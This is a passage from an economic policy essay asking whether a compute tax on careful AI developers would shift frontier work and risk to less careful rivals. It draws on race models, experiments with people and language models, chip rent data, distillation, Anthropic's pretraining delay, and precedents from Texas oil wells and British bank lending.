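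Gan derives a general condition for how rivals respond when one lab slows down slightly. They slow down too if the prize divided by B is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold rises to 3 with three labs, 8 with four and 15 with five, so a slight slowdown is more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more labs. Gan's example is exactly at the threshold for three labs, so a slight slowdown has almost no effect on rivals there, while a large one makes them slow down.

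Restraint by one lab can reduce risk even if its rivals speed up. Labs in the model can devote at most 95% of their compute to capability research. If both rivals reached that limit when the third lab slowed down, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 68%, because the restrained lab had been creating a third of the danger.

This depends on the labs being identical. If each rival instead created three times as much hazard as the restrained lab, the same response would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 77%. The displacement claim is about a careful developer with less careful rivals, and Gan's model doesn't include differences in care between labs.

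The model also leaves out several ways a slowdown could affect rivals. Each lab's compute is fixed, so rivals can't rent the chips that the restrained lab no longer needs or use revenue from its former customers to help them train. They also can't become more careful in response, as the careless developer did in Jensen and colleagues' model of compute prices.

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule could cut that chance by at most 21 percentage points, down from 69.

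### Safer labs may race harder

A government could try to make rivals safer instead of slower. Gan models raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute and finds that the labs race harder, with capability research rising from 50% to 75%. Each month of delay then prevents less harm, so the labs have less reason to wait. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but it would be 4% if a common rule also set the labs' pace.

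Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and outside audits, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects it to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race. In the model, a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

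### Publishing every finding

If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the race in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so speed wouldn't help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab and add to the danger they all face. A lab deciding whether to run an extra experiment would therefore weigh the full increase in risk, whereas a lab that keeps its findings private counts only its own third.

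Real open-weight releases fall well short of this. Developers usually publish a model some time after training it, so they keep their head start until then. They can also keep other research private, and the weights don't include all the methods used to produce them. Gan doesn't consider that published work also reaches foreign rivals.

The result offers little support for exempting open-weight developers from a tax. It holds only if every lab publishes everything, but under such an exemption some developers could publish their models while others kept racing in private. The model also includes only the danger of a failure or loss of control while labs are developing AI, not the danger of people misusing a published AI model.

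### Whether rivals can see and trust a slowdown

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh instead ask in *Racing to Ruin* whether a firm will stop when it sees its rival stop.

In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. Development can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. Once both have stopped, they keep earning from the technology they have and face no further danger.

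After its rival stops, a firm keeps developing AI until the disaster rate exceeds the growth rate of its profits. For example, if more development would raise its profits by 50% a year and the disaster rate is 30% a year, it continues.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they never go beyond the point where each would rather stop than continue alone. At that point, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will follow. If one firm stops earlier, its rival may continue for a while, but no further than the two would have gone together. In some cases the rival stops sooner because it has less competition.

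This reassuring result weakens if firms learn about each other's decisions late. Until its rival notices, a firm that stops loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens.

A lack of trust can be worse. Suppose some firms would never stop, whatever their rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 25%. The discount rate is 10% a year, and a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. A firm takes two years on average to find out that its rival has stopped. The table shows the value of each choice in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

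| What the firm does | If its rival is willing to stop | If its rival will never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing, as does its rival | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stops first and waits for its rival to notice | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Stops on a date when a willing rival also stops | 10.00 | 0.74 |
| Races past that date until it sees that its rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |

Stopping first is worthwhile if a firm thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping together on an agreed date is worthwhile if each firm thinks that chance is at least about 9%. Below 9%, both firms race until disaster, even if both were willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, they might stop together or keep racing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

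Those percentages are low because the example assumes such a dangerous race. If the chance of disaster in a year of racing were 45% instead of 63%, stopping first would require a 38% chance that the rival was willing to follow.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help firms stop racing. It makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival finds out sooner, but it also means a firm loses less by racing until the rival has visibly stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, each would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only if news arrives within 7 months.

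Some developers might never stop despite an AI risk tax, such as one that sees no danger or one whose government wants it to win no matter what. A tax may also build less trust than a voluntary slowdown would. A company that slows down by choice gives its rivals some evidence that it takes the danger seriously. If a tax slows it down, they learn mainly that it can't afford to go faster, and they may expect it to speed up again if the government repeals the tax.

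### When firms can slow down without stopping

Firms don't have to stop permanently. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger until the leading model gets ahead of safety research, so the firms can avoid disaster by advancing at speed g, which the paper calls pacing.

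Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If the disaster rate from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last because each firm gains by racing. If the disaster rate is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but constant racing can't. Between these thresholds, either can last.

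In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The disaster rate, adjusted for how danger grows during a race, is 0.9, which is between the two limits. A firm with a small lead slows down to the safe pace, but its rival keeps racing and catches up, after which both race. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only 1.5%, but that is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit.

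A rival willing to advance at the safe speed still races until it catches up with the leader, and then both firms keep to that speed. At first, the rival would look to an outsider like a developer taking advantage of the leader's restraint. Its catching up adds no danger in this model, because the danger depends only on the most advanced system. It would add danger if several developers could each cause a disaster, as in Gan's model.

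Secret models make it harder to keep a safe pace. In the middle range, each firm holds back because cheating would lead its rival to race. If a firm can develop a model in secret for a long time, that retaliation comes too late to deter it. With the same numbers and a constant disaster rate, each firm gets 0.40 if both keep a safe pace and 0.345 if both race. A firm that could race forever without its rival noticing would get 0.417, so it would cheat.

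A compute tax might help rivals check whether a competitor has really slowed down, because the tax authority would need records of how much compute each developer uses for training. Rivals could use those records if the authority published them. But the records wouldn't cover developers outside its jurisdiction, which careful companies may trust least.

### People playing the race

These models assume that firms calculate what is best for them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by having 338 participants play a simple AI race in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance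 of ending after each round.

The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

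The data supported neither of the two predictions made before the experiment: that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their answers in a separate test of risk preferences didn't predict how they played.

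Players were also more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. They were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent played Safe. This somewhat supports the idea that rivals match restraint, at least when they can see it immediately.

Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the evidence is weaker than the study's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded players' first moves. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

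If falling behind makes rivals less careful, it could do the same to the taxed developer. A careful developer that loses its lead because of a tax might become less careful as it tries to catch up.

Both patterns are exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed to testing them in advance. This makes the patterns more likely to be due to chance than confirmed predictions are. The game also leaves out the shared danger that matters most in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's. A setback hurt only the winner, so players had no reason to care whether their opponent took risks, except for how it affected their own chance of winning.

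### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to language models and added races with up to five players. The seven systems they tested had no common strategy. Even systems that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to an opponent's last move or to being behind. Adding players had no consistent effect, so the results don't help settle whether a more crowded race is more dangerous.

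It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Some could repeat the rules correctly but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected winnings. Relabeling the two choices could change what a model did, even though the game was the same. Pham and colleagues therefore warn against treating the models as substitutes for human players, and the models would be even less reliable as substitutes for AI companies.

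### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the closest real case, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety-related work.

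Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would matter much less in Gan's model. If a lab fell six weeks behind two equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 31%. But Gan's labs compete over a period of at least 18 months, and a company that needs to raise money or sign up customers this winter may care more about a short delay.

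Anthropic's six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI capabilities. If a rival is about to reach them, the delay hardly changes when they first appear. Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research, so it probably loses less than six weeks of progress. For the same reasons, a tax on one company could have little effect on when these capabilities first appear, even if it slowed that company a lot.

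The delay could still reduce risk, even if it barely changes the timing. Better security could make it harder for a less careful developer to steal the finished model, and better alignment could make the model itself less dangerous. Neither benefit depends on rivals slowing down. A tax would produce them only if it led the company to do more safety work, and it would leave the company less money for it.

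Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay announcing the delay a step in the right direction. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement would probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate.

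It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's rivals will do the same. They learned of the delay only at the end of November, after it had begun, so their releases that month can't have been a response to the announcement.

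## Chips, staff and ideas that pass to untaxed developers

A tax on careful developers can affect their rivals even if the rivals ignore it. It frees up chips and researchers for the rivals, which speeds them up, but it also leaves them fewer ideas to copy, which slows them down.

### Who takes the spare chips

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and nobody can add to them for a year. Careful developers rent 60 units and less careful ones rent 40, all for frontier work, at $100 a unit. For each $1 rise in the price they pay, careful developers rent 0.6 fewer units and less careful ones rent 0.4 fewer.

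The government then charges careful developers $10 a unit. At the old rent they would want only 54 units, leaving 6 idle. Owners would rather accept a lower rent than leave those chips unused, so the rent falls to $94, at which point every unit is in use again. Careful developers pay $104 including the tax and rent 57.6 units, while less careful ones pay $94 and rent 42.4. Less careful developers have taken all 2.4 units that careful ones gave up, so the displacement rate is 100%. If less careful developers create three times as much risk per unit, total risk rises from 180 points to 184.8.

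Supply rarely stays this fixed for long, because cloud companies postpone new data centers and chip makers cut production when rents fall. The table shows how the result changes.

| What happens to supply and spare chips | Fall in rent | Careful developers' frontier work | Less careful developers' frontier work | Displacement rate | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply stays fixed | $6.00 | 57.6 | 42.4 | 100% | +4.8 |
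| Supply shrinks by 1 unit per $1 fall in rent | $3.00 | 55.8 | 41.2 | 29% | −0.6 |
| Supply shrinks by 3 units per $1 fall in rent | $1.50 | 54.9 | 40.6 | 12% | −3.3 |
| Supply stays fixed, but careful developers use the chips to serve customers | None | 54.0 | 40.0 | 0% | −6.0 |

The first three rows follow from a short formula. When the rent falls by $1, less careful developers rent b more units and owners supply s fewer. Careful developers must therefore have given up b + s units, so the displacement rate is b/(b + s). This rate doesn't depend on the size of the tax or on how strongly careful developers respond to it. With a threefold gap in risk, the tax reduces risk only if s is more than twice b.

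The last row assumes that the tax covers only training and that the careful developers have more customers than they can serve. These developers move the 6 units from training to serving customers, so no chips reach the market and the rent doesn't change. But the extra income could pay for more training later.

Buyers that do no frontier work, such as a bank running a chatbot, also compete for spare chips. The chips they rent are unavailable to less careful developers, just as if supply had been cut. If these buyers respond to rents twice as strongly as less careful developers do, the displacement rate is only a third, even when supply is fixed.

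A chip already installed in an American data center will probably stay there, so its next user would avoid an American compute tax only by being below the threshold or doing something the tax doesn't cover. New chips can go to any country that export rules allow, and some reach other countries despite the rules. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions smuggling and cloud rental as ways for Chinese developers to get more compute.

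### The chip shortage of 2026

Chip rents rose sharply in the second half of 2026. In early September, the trading platform Ornn put the hourly rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, at $3.28. That was up 22% in a month, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), a Korean news report that attributed the rise to a shortage of newer chips. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026).

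The exact prices are uncertain. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in one index of completed deals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The newer B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in Ornn's September data and $9.52 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Some of that 41% difference may come from comparing two different measures.

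In a shortage like this one, chip makers already sell nearly everything they can produce, so a modest tax would do little to reduce production at first. The table's first row is therefore the best guide to the next year or so. Over several years, expected rents affect how many factories and data centers companies build, so the lower rows become more realistic.

Spare chips are useful for frontier training only if fast links connect thousands of them. In December, Elon Musk said that rents for large, fast clusters were rising while those for smaller, slower ones were falling, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). If a careful developer gave up a large cluster, another company would quickly take it, though that company might also be a careful developer. Scattered chips would more likely be used to run models for customers.

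A 10% compute tax would also be small compared with these swings in rent. Rising demand caused the swings, so they aren't evidence of how developers would respond to a tax, but they raised costs for both careful and careless developers.

### Researchers

People who can do frontier research are also scarce, and training more of them takes years. If taxed companies hired less, untaxed ones could recruit more easily.

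Lower pay makes it hard for developers in China to hire staff from American companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American companies pay about twice as much. They could cut salaries substantially and still offer more than DeepSeek, so most people who left would probably join another American company, though some might refuse to work for a careless one.

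Unlike a chip, a researcher who moves to an untaxed developer takes knowledge along. But a taxed company can keep its staff and give them different work, as Anthropic did during its six-week delay. It might hire more people, since a compute tax doesn't apply to salaries.

### When taxed firms draw resources away from rivals

Extra hiring by taxed companies could leave fewer staff for untaxed ones. *Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014) describes this effect for a carbon tax that covers only one of two industries. To cut its emissions, the taxed industry uses more labor and capital, for example to build wind turbines. If the total supply of labor and capital is fixed, the untaxed industry has less of both, so it produces less and emits less.

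The opposing force is that the taxed industry's prices rise and customers switch to the untaxed one. The working-paper version, by Fullerton, Karney and Baylis (2011), combines the two effects:

change in untaxed emissions = αθ(σU − σY) × rise in the tax

Here α is the taxed industry's share of labor and capital, and θ is carbon's share of its costs. σU measures how easily customers switch between the two products, and σY measures how easily taxed firms replace carbon with labor and capital. When α and θ are both 0.5, a 10% rise in the tax cuts the untaxed industry's emissions by almost 4% if σU is 0.5 and σY is 2. The same rise increases those emissions by almost 4% if σU is 1.5 and taxed firms can't replace carbon at all (σY is 0).

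The effect therefore requires products that aren't interchangeable, taxed firms that can replace the taxed input, and other inputs that can move between taxed and untaxed firms. Emissions in the untaxed industry fall overall only if σY is also greater than σU. In AI, chips would correspond to carbon, and researchers to labor and capital.

Researchers do move between American companies, but the other conditions seem to hold only weakly. Many customers can switch easily. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. Developers also can't easily replace chips with researchers, because researchers need chips. Epoch AI reports that most of the compute AI companies buy goes to experiments.

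Fullerton and colleagues also leave out a price effect that matters for chips. They point out that when a country taxes oil and buys less of it, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Their model fits coal better, because coal's price depends mainly on the cost of mining it, but chips are more like oil during a shortage.

The comparison also fails because more efficient training doesn't make a model any safer, whereas a wind turbine produces power without emissions. Safety staff are closer to a clean input. If a tax rewarded safety work, careful companies might recruit safety staff from less careful ones, leaving those rivals with more risk per unit of work.

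Even for carbon, the effect seems modest. Elliott and Fullerton (2013), in *Can a Unilateral Carbon Tax Reduce Emissions Elsewhere?*, looked for it in a detailed model of the world economy. They taxed only electricity because demand for it changes little with price. With every country taking part, leakage ranged from highly positive to slightly negative. Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2013), in *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, found that whenever leakage was negative in their simpler model, the tax left people worse off before counting the benefit of lower emissions.

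### How far behind the followers are

Untaxed developers may compete with the leaders for chips and also depend on them for ideas. Their lag behind the leaders is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, with the record of leading closed models. Open-weight models were four months behind on average, or six months if they had to beat the closed model's score outright. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

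In the latest figures, from December 3, Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

These numbers may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders can't include them in the comparison.

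The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where it matters more for catastrophic risk. In October, Barry estimated it at six to seven months using Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier models.

A short lag doesn't prove that followers depend on leaders. If Moonshot would have made the same progress alone, a six-week delay at every leading company would have closed nearly half of its 93-day gap. If Moonshot gets most of its ideas from the leaders, the delay would eventually slow its progress too.

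### What followers learn from leaders

Epoch AI's data suggest that followers get a lot of help. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet Chinese models remained only months behind. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1.

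Followers can also train their models on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation and doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on many of DeepSeek-R1's skills, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But small models learn less this way. On GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, R1 scored 72%, while models trained on its answers scored 62% with 32 billion parameters and 34% with 1.5 billion.

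Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for much of a tenfold gap in compute, but probably not all of it. Followers still have to do their own research, and MiniMax and Z.ai spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Ideas also pass from followers to leaders, especially from followers that publish their models. Gan models the extreme case, in which every lab publishes every finding.

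Most public information about distillation by rivals comes from accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper*, a blog post by ignacyr, reports that the director of the White House science office later accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with answers from Claude Fable 5, but gave the public no proof. Moonshot replied that only 37 days separated the two releases, too few to train a leading model. The short gap is good evidence that Moonshot didn't train the whole model on Fable 5's answers, but weaker evidence that it didn't use them in the last stage of training or use answers from older Claude models.

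### If the leaders slow down

How much a follower slows when the leader slows depends on how much progress the follower can make alone. Suppose the leader makes one month of progress each month, while the follower makes 0.6 months of progress through its own research and gains a tenth of the gap between them by copying the leader. If the follower is four months behind, it gains 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 month of progress each month, so the gap stays at four months. The four-month gap is Epoch AI's estimate, and the other numbers are invented.

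If a tax slows the leader by 20%, the follower gradually closes the gap to two months' worth of progress. With less to copy, it then also moves 20% slower than before. If the tax halves the leader's speed, the follower overtakes it and continues at 0.6 times the leader's untaxed speed, which is the speed it can manage alone. Slowing the leader therefore slows the follower, but not below that speed.

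This calculation can also include the spare chips. In the fixed-supply example, careful developers lost 4% of their chips and less careful ones gained 6%. If research speeds change in the same proportions, the careful leader's speed falls to 0.96 and the less careful follower's own research rises to 0.636. The follower still ends up 4% slower than before the tax, because it can't stay faster than the leader for long. But the gap shrinks from 4 months to 3.2, so the leader loses a fifth of the lead it could have used for safety work.

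All of this assumes that the tax slows every leader. If it slows only one, followers can copy from the others.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

A follower may also hold back to see whether a leader's release goes wrong. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now, or test it privately and decide later. A release reveals whether the system is safe. If the two systems are similar, the rival also learns about its own system without releasing it.

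Suppose there is a 20% chance that both systems are unsafe and an 80% chance that both are safe. Safe systems earn a combined $10 billion in each of two periods. If the systems are unsafe, the firms that release them pay a combined $50 billion and then withdraw them. Private tests catch half of unsafe systems, and a firm that releases first keeps 60% of the later market. The table gives a firm's expected profit in billions of dollars.

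| What the firm does | If its rival releases now | If its rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Releases now | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Waits | 3.2 | 0.25 |

Each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one releases and the other waits to learn from it. If a tax leads the first firm to wait, the follower has nobody to learn from. Releasing is then worth $2.8 billion to the follower and waiting only $0.25 billion, so the follower releases first.

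The follower would keep waiting if it had better tests that caught 90% of unsafe systems, because waiting would then be worth $3.05 billion even with nobody to learn from. A developer that tests poorly is therefore more likely to take the leader's place, which is a problem if poor testing is part of what makes it less careful.

When being first matters a lot, the firms race instead. If tests were perfect and the first firm to release got 90% of the later market, both would release immediately and earn $3 billion each, although each would earn $4 billion if both tested first. Choi and colleagues found that such races are more likely when the two systems are more similar. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, firms go from racing, to waiting for each other, to not releasing in the first period.

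The model covers only releases, so a firm could keep training a more capable system while it waits. It also assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system, which isn't possible with open weights. And a follower can draw the wrong conclusion from a leader's successful release, because if the leader's safeguards were the reason it went well, a rival without them would learn little about its own system.

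### Whether being first creates most of the risk

A flat compute tax charges the same for the tenth model of a given size as for the first. The objection to *Data Taxation*, that the first developer adds more risk than those that follow, applies here too. When the first developer reaches a dangerous capability, nobody has prepared defenses yet, and rivals learn that the goal is possible and gain a model to copy.

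If the objection is right, a tax should fall mainly on the leading developers, even if they are careful. Taxing models far behind the frontier would achieve little. One suggestion is to tax only models above a certain fraction of the size of the current leader's model, and to charge more the further a model exceeds that threshold.

The objection also makes it more important which developer reaches a capability first. Suppose that reaching it first creates 10 points of risk if the developer is careful and 30 if it isn't, while repeating it creates 1 point for a careful developer and 3 for a careless one. If the careful developer is first and its careless rival repeats the work, the total is 13. A tax that delays both without changing their order leaves the total at 13 but gives everyone more time to prepare. If the tax delays the careful developer so much that its rival is first, the total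 is 31.

The example assumes that reproducing a capability adds little risk, which is more plausible for loss of control than for misuse. The second developer may publish the capability in an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October researchers used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Closed models were already months ahead of GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity. For misuse, the first developer to publish a capability may matter more than the first to reach it, and a tax on the leader delays publication only if the publisher needs the leader's help.

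## What partial taxes and rules did in other industries

Governments have often taxed or regulated only part of an industry, or made a rule much more expensive for some firms than for others. In Texas, an insurance rule drove out small oil producers with poor environmental records, which fits the screening claim. In Britain, banks not covered by a set of rules took up about a third of the lending that the rules discouraged, which fits the displacement claim.

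### Oil producers that left Texas

An oil or gas well that has stopped producing can leak into groundwater unless its owner plugs it with cement. Plugging a well costs thousands of dollars, and small companies could avoid the bill by going bankrupt. In the 1990s, most Texas producers met the state's financial requirements by paying a $100 annual "Good Guy Fee", an option available to firms with a clean record.

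A 2001 law replaced the fee with a bond, which is an insurer's or bank's promise to pay the state if the producer leaves damage behind. A company with up to ten wells needed a bond of at most $25,000. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) puts the typical premium at 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value a year, so a $25,000 bond would cost $500 a year at 2%. A company that looked likely to pollute or go bankrupt might have to pay 15%, or $3,750, and put up collateral too.

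Each producer had to comply when its annual license came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used this staggered start to separate the effect of the rule from that of oil prices and other trends. The table shows the share of producers that left the industry in each March-to-February year, based on figures in the paper's online appendix.

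| Producers by size | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All producers | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

The smallest fifth of producers each had revenue below about $27,000 a year, in 2010 dollars, so a $3,750 premium would have taken at least 14% of it. The largest fifth each had revenue above about $1 million, and the rule barely affected them. Boomhower estimates that the rule made an extra 5% to 7% of all producers leave. Some of them might have left soon anyway, since departures were unusually low the following year.

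The producers that left also had worse records. In the 2015 version of the study, they had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed. Plugging every well would have cost more than two years' revenue for 22% of the producers that left, compared with 10% of those that stayed.

About 88% of the leases held by departing firms passed to other operators, and Boomhower found that most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Texas therefore had a lot of displacement, but mostly toward safer firms. If a company that creates 3 points of risk per well sells ten wells to a company that creates 1 point per well, the risk from those wells falls from 30 points to 10, even if all ten stay open.

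### What happened to pollution

Departing firms abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterward. Violations of water-protection rules fell by almost a quarter. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers accounted for the drop, while violations by large ones didn't change meaningfully. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

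The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on departures, because it mostly compares Texas before and after the law. The blowout figures look like an especially doubtful measure of the bonds' effect. The small companies that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas had caused only about 40% of its blowouts, so the total would have fallen by only that much even if they had stopped having blowouts altogether. The rest of the drop must have come from larger companies, which the rule barely affected, or from some other change. Abandoned wells are better evidence, because small companies had left nearly all of them.

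Most of the improvement also seems to have come from producers that stayed rather than from careless ones leaving, though the estimates are rough. In the 2015 version, violations per well fell by 19% across all firms and by 16% among those that remained in business throughout. For blowouts, the figures were 67% and 62%. Insurers charged safer firms less for the bonds, which gave the remaining firms a reason to be careful. A flat tax on computing would not give developers that incentive.

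Other research on oil and gas is mixed on who takes over. Lange and Redlinger (2018) found that stricter drilling regulations led smaller operators to cut production and leave, with no measurable effect on overall drilling or production. That fits the Texas pattern. But *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that as American wells age, they often go to companies with lower revenue, especially if the wells earn little. These wells later produce about as much as similar wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. A seller can avoid a future cleanup bill this way if the buyer can't afford to pay it and doesn't have to post a bond large enough to cover it.

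### Lending that moved to foreign branches

Banks fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors have to. Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money, so a higher capital requirement works somewhat like a tax on lending. From 1998 to 2007, British regulators set a separate requirement for each bank, from 8% to 23% of its assets, weighted by risk. These requirements covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' branches in Britain, which followed their home countries' rules, typically a flat 8%.

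In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) studied 104 banks subject to British capital requirements and 173 branches not subject to them. When regulators raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, growth in its lending to businesses outside finance fell by about 6 to 8 percentage points. When regulated banks cut their lending by 1%, branches that served the same industries increased theirs by about 3%.

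The branches replaced only part of the lost lending because they were much smaller. The average regulated bank lent £9.5 billion a quarter, or about £988 billion for all 104. The average branch lent £630 million, or about £109 billion for all 173. If the regulated banks cut lending by 1%, they would lend £9.9 billion less, and a 3% increase at the branches would replace £3.3 billion of it, a displacement rate of about 33%.

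This is fairly good evidence of cause and effect. The regulators based their decisions mainly on a bank's organization and controls, not on how fast it had been lending, so a lending slowdown is unlikely to have caused the higher requirements. But 33% probably underestimates how much lending moved, since some borrowers could have turned to lenders abroad or sold bonds. The study also measures the effect of changing a single bank's requirement, and a bank might cut its lending less if all its regulated competitors faced the same increase.

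In the break-even formula, a displacement rate of 33% cancels the benefit of a rule if the firms that take up the work create three times as much risk. Aiyar and colleagues didn't measure how risky the branches' loans were. The branches were still regulated in their home countries, and the regulated banks held more capital behind each loan they kept. Tighter requirements could easily have made banking safer even though a third of the lending moved.

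Regulated banks showed no significant tendency to take up one another's lost lending. But some of the loans that moved probably stayed within the same company. In preliminary work, Aiyar and colleagues found that banking groups with both a regulated subsidiary and an exempt branch shifted loans from the subsidiary to the branch, and that this shift was stronger than the one between unrelated banks. Such a group may be just as careful as before, but it has avoided the requirement.

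### Electricity from outside California

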